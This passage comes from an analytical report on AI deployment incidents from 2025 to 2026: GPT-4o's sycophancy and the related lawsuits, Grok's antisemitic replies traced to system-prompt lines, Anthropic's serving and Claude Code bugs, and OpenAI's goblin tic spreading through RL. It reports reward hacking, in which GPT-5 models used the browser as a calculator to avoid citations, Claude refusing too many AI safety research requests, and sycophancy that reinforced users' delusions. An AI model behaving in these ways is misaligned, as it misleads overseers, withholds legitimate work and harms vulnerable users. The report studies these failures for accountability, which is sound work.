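Their loyalty supports one part of OpenAI's defense, because the A/B test correctly measured what people liked. A substantial group liked this manner enough to pay for it and to protest when they lost it. Their loyalty also shows the limit of OpenAI's first promise, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, since these users had been satisfied for a long time. Clicks on the first day and subscriptions a year later don't measure whether the relationship was good for them.

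### Lawsuits

Plaintiffs have since made allegations in court about GPT-4o's behavior. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his life in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* describes their case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company in the United States. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant and went along with him instead of stopping him. In an April 2026 suit, described in The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, the plaintiff alleges that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions for months and helped him harass her.

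By June 2026, a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Several complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. That claim concerns GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, not the April 2025 update.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed suit in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

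Little of the conduct in the individual cases happened during the five days in April. Adam Raine began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, and the stalking case involves months of use that continued into July. The suits are mainly about versions that OpenAI considered good enough to keep, including the one it restored.

They will also have to show that the chatbot caused harm, which is hard. OpenAI says it is still unclear how much AI contributes to such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested ordinary users with specially built chatbots that were more sycophantic than any of the models it had compared, and found that even these did not push participants toward more polarized choices. But an average across participants is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects someone in a mental health crisis.

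### A missing forecast or an overruled warning?

OpenAI's postmortem mostly supports the view that the company lacked foresight. Each change had looked beneficial, nobody had written a test that would have caught their combined effect, and the company admits that it can't predict every issue. But the newspaper's reporting suggests that OpenAI overruled a warning. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back had risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

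Krueger was describing a general danger. So were the staff who warned against relying too much on user signals, although their warning was closer to the actual cause. Neither account describes anyone predicting from the planned changes that this combination would produce a strongly sycophantic model. The evidence therefore suggests that, at the training stage, people failed to foresee the result.

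The evidence suggests that OpenAI overruled a warning when it released the update. Nobody had to predict the fault, because several people whose job was to judge the model's manner had already talked with it and recognized the problem. They may not have known how serious it would be for a user in distress, but they knew enough to ask for a delay. OpenAI could have spent a few days showing HH bad business plans and delusional messages and counting how often it approved of them.

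Giving testers more influence over release decisions, as OpenAI has promised, would probably have stopped HH. But testers can object to flattery only if they notice it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that week that GPT-4o had caused an uproar only because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skillfully could win the A/B test and please the testers too, so OpenAI would get no warning.

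## July 2025 to April 2026: Changes to serving code and settings at xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update because the flattery was in the trained model. xAI and Anthropic have since described failures that occurred without any retraining. Their engineers changed the instructions a model received, the machines that ran it or the code that selected its words, and users got worse answers from the same weights.

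### Grok's old instructions

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated some of the code that prepares input for Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation. The update had restored instructions that xAI had stopped using, and staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" that identified three lines as responsible. The first described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the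 user over its other values and to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI published an ablation, which OpenAI never did for GPT-4o. But xAI gave no figures, and readers can't tell whether any one of the lines would have been enough to cause the behavior by itself.

xAI also claimed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes. This is true if it means that the update did not touch the model's weights. But an instruction to match the tone of a post would not make every model praise Hitler, and what a model does with a hateful post depends on its training. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, says he would train a model against hateful replies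 or run a filter to catch them. Relying on a system prompt alone would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He spoke before xAI had explained itself, and he thought a change in training more likely than a stray instruction.

Other critics objected to the suggestion that the behavior was an accident, since someone at xAI had written those instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls the explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the behavior to Elon Musk's efforts to build his politics into Grok. Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts part of the blame on users. The historian Angus Johnston called that account "easily falsified", according to a TechCrunch report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted.

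A later New York Times analysis partly supports both xAI and its critics. According to The Decoder's summary, a business version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions answered political questions about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini. So the prompt mattered a great deal, as xAI said, but the slant in the public version was deliberate. On July 15, a week after the incident, xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. The accident was that these particular old lines had returned on July 7 without anyone deciding to use them again.

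In May, an employee had changed Grok's prompt without permission, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat quotes xAI's promise then to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks on changes to them. The July lines arrived through a code update, and xAI has not said whether the new checks covered such updates. Publishing the prompts may have led people to blame the wrong instruction. PolitiFact reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had publicly added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Many people took it for the cause when xAI deleted it after the incident, but it was not among the three lines that xAI later blamed.

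### Three faults at once in Claude

Anthropic serves its model Claude on three kinds of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own API (the interface their software uses to call the model) or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Each kind of chip needs its own optimized code, and Anthropic aims for the same answer quality on all three.

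In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the complaints to three unrelated bugs that overlapped in time.

The earliest was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. Short requests got worse answers on these servers, although Anthropic doesn't explain why. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to the load-balancing software, which spreads requests over the available machines. This unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context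 servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing error was a small problem as long as few requests reached the wrong servers. The load-balancing change would have been harmless with correct routing, but combined with the error it multiplied the number of bad answers by twenty.

The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-ups usually went there too. If each request had been routed independently, a user who sent 50 requests at the original 0.8% rate would have had about a one in three chance of reaching a bad server at least once, usually for a single answer. Sticky routing would have sent fewer users to a bad server, but kept some of them there for a whole conversation. This is partly why the complaints contradicted one another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's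 programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%.

The next bug, which was easier to recognize, began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimization on them sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug was similar to the fault that filled ChatGPT's answers with nonsense in February 2024, but much rarer. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

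The last bug began with a repair.

### How the most probable token could vanish

Claude picks each token using a method called top-p sampling. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. At higher temperatures the choice is random, so a missing token would be much harder to notice.

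Anthropic deployed a workaround and found the cause later. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, which uses 32 bits. A default setting therefore let the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, carry out some operations in fp32 to save time.

Calculating only some steps more precisely can cause errors, because the steps have to be consistent with one another. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/256, or about 0.0039, while fp32 can distinguish values less than a ten-millionth apart. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.9950. One operation looks up the highest probability in bf16 and gets 0.9961, the nearest value available. Another then checks in fp32 which tokens have a probability that high. None does, so the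 software discards the most probable token. Similarly, tokens with probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005 both become 0.4004 in bf16, so two operations can rank them differently. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes this kind of mismatch.

By August 11 the engineers had traced the December problem to the compiler setting, which was behaving as its makers intended. They rewrote the sampling code so that the precision matched and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the problem it addressed. Anthropic dates the deployment to August 25 in one part of the postmortem and to August 26 in another. August 26 is more likely, because *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of status notices from the time, dates the start of a bug in the smaller model Haiku 3.5 to that day.

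The diagnosis and repair of the precision problem were correct, but the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in an operation called approximate top-k. Finding the k most probable tokens exactly takes a lot of sorting, and because the model is spread over tens of chips or more, the chips have to exchange data to do it. The approximate version is faster but can make mistakes among the least probable of the k tokens, where they hardly matter. On TPUs, a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, dropping the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together).

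Anthropic doesn't explain how the workaround concealed the second fault. Presumably a patch that protects the most probable token protects it from any fault. Either way, the second fault had no visible symptoms for the engineers to notice while the workaround was in place.

Removing a workaround is therefore risky even after someone has fixed the problem it was written for. It is safer to install the fix, keep the workaround for a while and have the software count how often the workaround still changes the result. If the fix is complete and nothing else is wrong, the count should be zero. Anthropic doesn't say whether it tried anything like this.

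The compiler bug was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic noticed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. Reports about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so the company reversed it for that model on September 12. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

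Claude had been using the faulty shortcut because exact top-k had been prohibitively slow. During the investigation, engineers found that this was no longer true, so they switched to exact top-k and accepted a minor loss of efficiency.

### Why the checks missed these bugs

Before fully deploying a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the new version, and released it to a small group of machines or users. None of these checks caught the bugs. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong word in the middle of an answer may not change the final score.

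Random variation in evaluation scores is another reason the problem was hard to detect. On a benchmark of 500 questions that a model usually gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one run to the next. If misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others, the average score would drop by only 1.6 points even in the worst hour, when 16% of traffic was misrouted, and by less than a tenth of a point at the original 0.8%. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Evaluations outside the production system would not have shown the routing error, however precise they were, because the error was in how real traffic reached the servers.

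Privacy rules also slowed the search. They limit engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly unreported ones, so engineers often could not see the answers people were complaining about. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't connect them to that day's load-balancing change, because it was routine.

Anthropic said in the same account that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Many users suspected that it did, both then and seven months later.

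### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code lets the model work on a programming project by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands. Each of these actions is a tool call. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, again traced the problems to three separate changes, all in the software around the model. Requests that customers sent directly through the API were unaffected.

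| Change | In effect | Purpose | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Quicker, cheaper return to old sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter output | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

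Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company made high the default again.

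This is the least surprising of the three, because Anthropic had measured the loss in quality before it made the change. It misjudged how much its customers would mind. The change also makes the company's statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" harder to accept without qualification, because Anthropic knowingly chose a default that gave slightly worse answers. The weights stayed the same, but that matters little to a programmer whose code got worse.

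### Reasoning that disappeared every turn

The cache change was meant to save money and time when someone resumed a Claude Code session after at least an hour without activity. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request. Anthropic's servers keep their work on that text in a cache, so the next request costs less if it begins with the same text. The cache entry expires after an hour without activity, and the servers must process the whole conversation again at the next request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) repeats an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which someone who returns to a session of 900,000 tokens can use up a large part of their allowance with one message.

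Since the cache was lost anyway, the engineers decided to drop the model's old reasoning from the conversation once at that point. But the code did it on every turn for the rest of the session, because each request set the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude's context still contained its edits but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. If the user sent a message while a tool call was running, the code dropped even the current turn's reasoning.

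The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Each deletion altered the earlier part of the conversation, so the next request no longer matched the cache and the servers had to process much of the text again. Anthropic believes this is why users reported reaching their usage limits sooner.

The code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Staff had trouble seeing the bug partly because of two unrelated experiments. One, which only staff had, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Even employees who tried the public version could miss the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

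Like the December 2024 workaround, the display change was made for another purpose and happened to hide a fault. This time it hid the fault from the people looking for it while customers were running into it. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers had the same display change, so it's unclear how many the bug affected.

Anthropic calls a session that has been idle for an hour a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes it as his normal way of working. He had 11 such sessions open, had recently closed dozens more, and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. A tester who starts a fresh session for every test would miss a bug that a customer who leaves a project overnight would trigger every morning.

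Anthropic later had its automated reviewer check the faulty code again. Running on Opus 4.7, with all the repositories (separate collections of code) needed to understand the change, the reviewer found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a capable enough reviewer with all the relevant code could have found the bug before release. The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature, so a reviewer with the code for only one of them could not have checked how the others behaved. Anthropic is now giving its reviewer access to more repositories.

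However, this test covered only one bug. Anthropic does not report how many times it ran each model or how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised. It also already knew where the fault was when it chose the repositories. A reviewer that also flags many harmless changes would be far less useful in daily work than this result suggests.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the model's release, engineers added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. They tested the new prompt for several weeks and found no drop in scores on the evaluations they ran. Anthropic released the prompt with the model on April 16.

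After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company took the instruction out on April 20.

A plausible reason for the drop is that the text between tool calls stays in the conversation, where the model rereads it before its next step. A rule meant to cut chatter to the user would then also cut the model's notes on what it had just found. Anthropic doesn't offer this explanation, but its remark that length helps with hard problems is consistent with it.

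The evidence for the 3% drop is weak. If a company runs enough evaluations, one of them will fall by a few percent through chance. Chance is less likely here because the same evaluation fell for two models, but Anthropic does not say how noisy the test is or how many others it ran. It also writes that the limits did their harm "in combination with other prompt changes", without naming those changes or reporting scores with and without them. Still, the company was right to remove the line without waiting for better evidence, because losing the token savings did little harm.

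InfoQ reports that after the announced reversal, a Reddit user still found in the prompt instructions to be brief. The user wrote a script to counter them and got better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five bad habits, including failing to reread source material, so its results can't confirm the effect of the word limits in particular.

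### Suspicions of rationing

Anthropic shipped all three changes to save time or tokens. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports widespread speculation that the company was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Company representatives at first implied that nothing was wrong, then said that some changes had been for users' benefit. Some customers said they felt "gaslit", and several canceled their subscriptions.

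Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems had "specific technical causes". These can both be true, because a company short of capacity has more reason to look for savings, and a change made to save capacity can break something without anyone intending to degrade the product. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who doubted that Anthropic had pruned idle sessions to reduce latency and suspected that the real motive was cost. The postmortem mentions both latency and cost, although by "cost" Anthropic means what users pay to resume a session.

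According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), about seven weeks passed between the first change and the explanation. During that time, developers could not tell whether their own code, their instructions or the tool was at fault.

### What 6,852 session files can show

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, made the most detailed complaint. She argued on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. She posted under a username, but PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* notes that she had linked to the same GitHub account in a LinkedIn post three weeks earlier. The full analysis, also available in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls from four programming projects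 between January 30 and April 1, 2026.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are counts of recorded actions, so they don't depend on anyone's impression of quality. An agent that edits a file without reading it will make more mistakes, and one user saw this happen far more often. The analysis attributes the change to shorter reasoning. Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the session files in early March, so the analysis estimated the length of each block of reasoning from the length of the signature attached to it. In the 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the typical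 block had already shrunk by 67% by late February.

Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changes only what users see. Someone who analyzes the stored files may think the model has stopped reasoning when it hasn't. This answers the claim that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, but it doesn't explain the estimated drop in February, when the reasoning was still fully visible. Cherny pointed to two other changes to explain that drop. Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how long it thinks, on February 9 and had lowered the default effort in early March.

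The model read 6.3 files per edit in the week of February 2 but only 2.8 in the week of February 16, so most of the decline came before March 4, when the earliest of Anthropic's three changes took effect. The data end on April 1, six days after the cache change and two weeks before the word limits. The symptoms do "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, as InfoQ writes, but the dates mostly don't match. Adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but Anthropic does not list it as a cause.

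The user's habits also changed, which makes any single explanation doubtful. In February the user, a single engineer, ran one to three sessions at a time. In March the engineer ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, and the number of requests rose from 1,498 to 119,341. More agents working at once, on newer projects and with less supervision, might well read less and need more correction even if the model were unchanged. The good period is also a small sample, with about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 from March 8 to 23, as estimated from the percentages.

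Some of the other evidence is weaker still. A script that catches the model making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but its owner wrote it in response to such incidents, so it may not have existed before that date. The analysis also compares signature lengths by hour of the day for signs of rationing. Before March 8, the typical signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour as in the worst. Afterward it was 8.8 times as long, which the analysis presents as a sign that Anthropic was adjusting the model's reasoning to the load on its servers. But the longest typical signature after March 8 comes from an hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the ratio is again 2.6.

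Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, wrote the analysis from its user's logs. The counts may well be right, but the analysis attributes all of them to too little reasoning without testing other explanations. It is good evidence that something changed for this user in mid-February. Finding out what changed would require running the same tasks on the same projects with adaptive thinking on and off, and at high and medium effort.

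Other outside measurements are inconclusive. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found flaws in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 51% with the older Opus 4.1. Veracode's results show no real decline, but they compare two models and provide little evidence about changes to Claude Code.

### Promises from September, gaps in April

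Anthropic had promised better evaluations in September 2025, and seven months later its customers again noticed problems that its evaluations had missed.

| Promise in September 2025 | What Anthropic admitted in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations | Evaluations at first did not reproduce the complaints, and the word limits passed weeks of tests |
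| Continuous quality evaluations on the systems that serve real users | Too few staff used the public version of Claude Code |
| Faster tools for investigating users' reports | Early reports were again hard to tell from normal variation, and the cache bug took over a week to find |

Anthropic's promises concerned the servers that run the model, and the new faults were in Claude Code itself. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from these faults that the company ignored its promises. In April, it could confirm immediately that the servers and the API were working properly, whereas the previous August it had needed weeks to find out what was wrong with the servers. A test that sends single questions to the model would not detect the faults in Claude Code.

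The April promises are about Claude Code. Anthropic says more of its staff will use exactly the version customers have. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and test the effect of individual lines. It will release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, after a waiting period. These measures would probably have caught the word limits. They would have caught the cache bug only if someone had left a test session idle for more than an hour and then resumed it.

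## November 2025 to 2026: Rewards that taught models unintended habits

Anthropic could undo its Claude Code changes by editing software because it hadn't retrained the model. A habit learned in training is harder to remove. OpenAI first measured an odd habit of this kind in November 2025 but found its source only after releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By then, OpenAI was already training its next model.

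### Goblins and gremlins

OpenAI's models kept putting creatures such as goblins into their metaphors. According to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

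OpenAI doesn't say how common the words had been before, and the increase did not especially alarm its staff. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had jumped. One "little goblin" in an answer can be charming, so a test that grades answers one at a time would be unlikely to mark it down. The habit became obvious only when someone counted words across many answers.

Users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

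Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. Their rate was 66.7/2.5, or 26.7 times the overall average, and the rate for all other responses was 33.3/97.5, or 0.34 times the average. Training did not necessarily cause this difference. The Nerdy prompt told the model to use language playfully, which OpenAI says partly explains the quirk, and people who pick a nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games.

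### Which reward favored the creatures

OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers generated during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Using the same task matters because answers to a request for a fairy tale may mention goblins and also tend to score high for other reasons.

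One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out in the audit because in 76.2% of the datasets it scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than those that didn't.

OpenAI gives neither the size of the advantage nor the number of datasets. There must have been at least 21, since 16 out of 21 is the smallest fraction that rounds to 76.2%. If there were exactly 21 and the reward had no real tendency either way, chance would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. That is high enough to matter when staff have checked several rewards and picked the most suspicious one. If the result were 32 out of 42, the probability would be below one in a thousand.

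The audit also can't show that the reward favored the creature words themselves. Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored that playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and rescoring the answer, but it doesn't report doing so. The distinction may not matter much for the model's habits, because RL makes a high-scoring answer more likely as a whole, including words that added nothing to its score. A tic that usually accompanies playful writing can therefore spread with it.

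### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. In theory, it should have affected only Nerdy conversations, because at the RL optimum a reward for one prompt does not affect the answers to others.

A real network uses the same parameters to answer all prompts, so it does not treat them separately. In a simplified model, let the logarithm of the odds that an answer contains a creature word be a in an ordinary conversation and a + b when the Nerdy instructions are present. The Nerdy reward pushes up the sum a + b. A standard training step changes each number in proportion to its effect on the score, and a and b have the same effect, so both rise equally. If both rise by 0.5, the odds of a creature word grow by a factor of 2.7 under the Nerdy prompt and by a factor of 1.6 everywhere else. The habit would appear only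 under the Nerdy prompt if training raised b alone.

The measured spread was even stronger. OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For a rare word, this means that almost all of the change went into a. Training had made creature words more likely in general and had hardly tied them to the instructions that were supposed to call for them.

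If both rates grow by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. Suppose goblins start at 1 per 100,000 ordinary answers and 78 per 100,000 Nerdy ones, and training triples both. The rates become 3 and 234, and the ratio is still 78. The training that OpenAI tracked therefore probably did not create the large gap between Nerdy and everything else, which must have come mostly from the prompt, the users or earlier training. The gap helped the investigators look in the right place, but it doesn't measure the reward's effect.

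The parallel growth could also have come from new training data with more creatures in it, which would have raised both rates even if the Nerdy reward had done nothing. An ablation of that reward could have ruled this out, but OpenAI published none. It claims only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training, which is a reasonable conclusion. The audit identified a particular reward that favored the habit, which is more than OpenAI published about the rewards behind GPT-4o's flattery. Controlled experiments on other models have also shown that narrow training can have broad effects.

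### From rollouts back into training data

OpenAI also describes how the habit could grow from one model to the next. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word, so the word appears in more rollouts. OpenAI uses some rollouts as example answers for SFT, and a model trained on them produces the word more readily.

SFT can break any remaining link between the creatures and the Nerdy prompt. It trains the model to imitate every word of an example, including words that had nothing to do with the example's high score. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reused answers kept their original instructions. If they no longer included the Nerdy prompt, the next model would have learned directly to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

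The two stages also multiply each other's effects, because RL starts from the model that SFT produced. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this makes the rate of creature words grow out of control. Suppose RL multiplies that rate by 2.75 in every generation of models. Part of each new model's SFT data consists of rollouts from the previous model, and the rest contains creature words at their original rate. The table gives the rate after RL as a multiple of that original rate.

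| Share of SFT data from the previous model | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Without reuse, every generation ends with the same mild habit. With 30% reuse, the rate levels off at 11 times the original. Above 1/2.75, or about 36%, the rate keeps growing until the word is no longer rare. Companies often keep only the highest-scoring rollouts, which would make the growth faster because the reward favors answers with creatures.

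OpenAI has some evidence that this happened. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not say what share of the data these examples made up or how many came from Nerdy rollouts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from reusing data.

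### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users began to see goblins only as often as everyone else, mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the reward had spread the habit to other prompts.

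GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy conversations from the comparison. The company explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, but these fixes can only help models that haven't yet gone through the corrected stages of training.

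OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban. The instruction did not remove the habit from the model, just as editing GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025 had not removed its flattery.

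OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a later model that didn't mention goblins would not show which measure had worked. Applying both makes sense for a harmless tic, but if the habit were harmful, the company would want to know whether it could safely reuse old rollouts after removing the faulty reward.

### A browser used as a calculator

Another habit appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool to do a calculation and then behaved as though it had searched for something. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to reward. Among the GPT-5 models they studied, it was the only significant new kind of misaligned behavior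 in ChatGPT that they knew of.

In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists the same habit as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The two names together suggest how training could have produced it. If a reward favors answers that use the browser, and another rule requires the model to cite what it finds there, the model can get the reward with a quick calculation that counts as browsing but leaves nothing to cite. This is a guess, because neither document identifies the reward or the error responsible. Calling the habit reward hacking points to a cause in training, but explains much less than the audit of rewards in the goblin case.

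The team found that the habit was rare but persistent. They had a model label answers from real conversations, and it found the habit in 11.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 answers (about one in 9,100) and 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers (about one in 2,800). A tester who read a thousand unrelated GPT-5.4 answers would have had about a 30% chance of seeing even one case.

OpenAI was already looking for calculator hacking when it released GPT-5.4, but the rate still tripled. Before looking at the real figures, the team had predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulated conversations and the real service.

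### What Anthropic traced to its training data and tasks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Claude refused too many requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the problem to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behavior to agents, meaning models that act through tools. The imbalance caused Claude to refuse prompts that had certain stylistic features.

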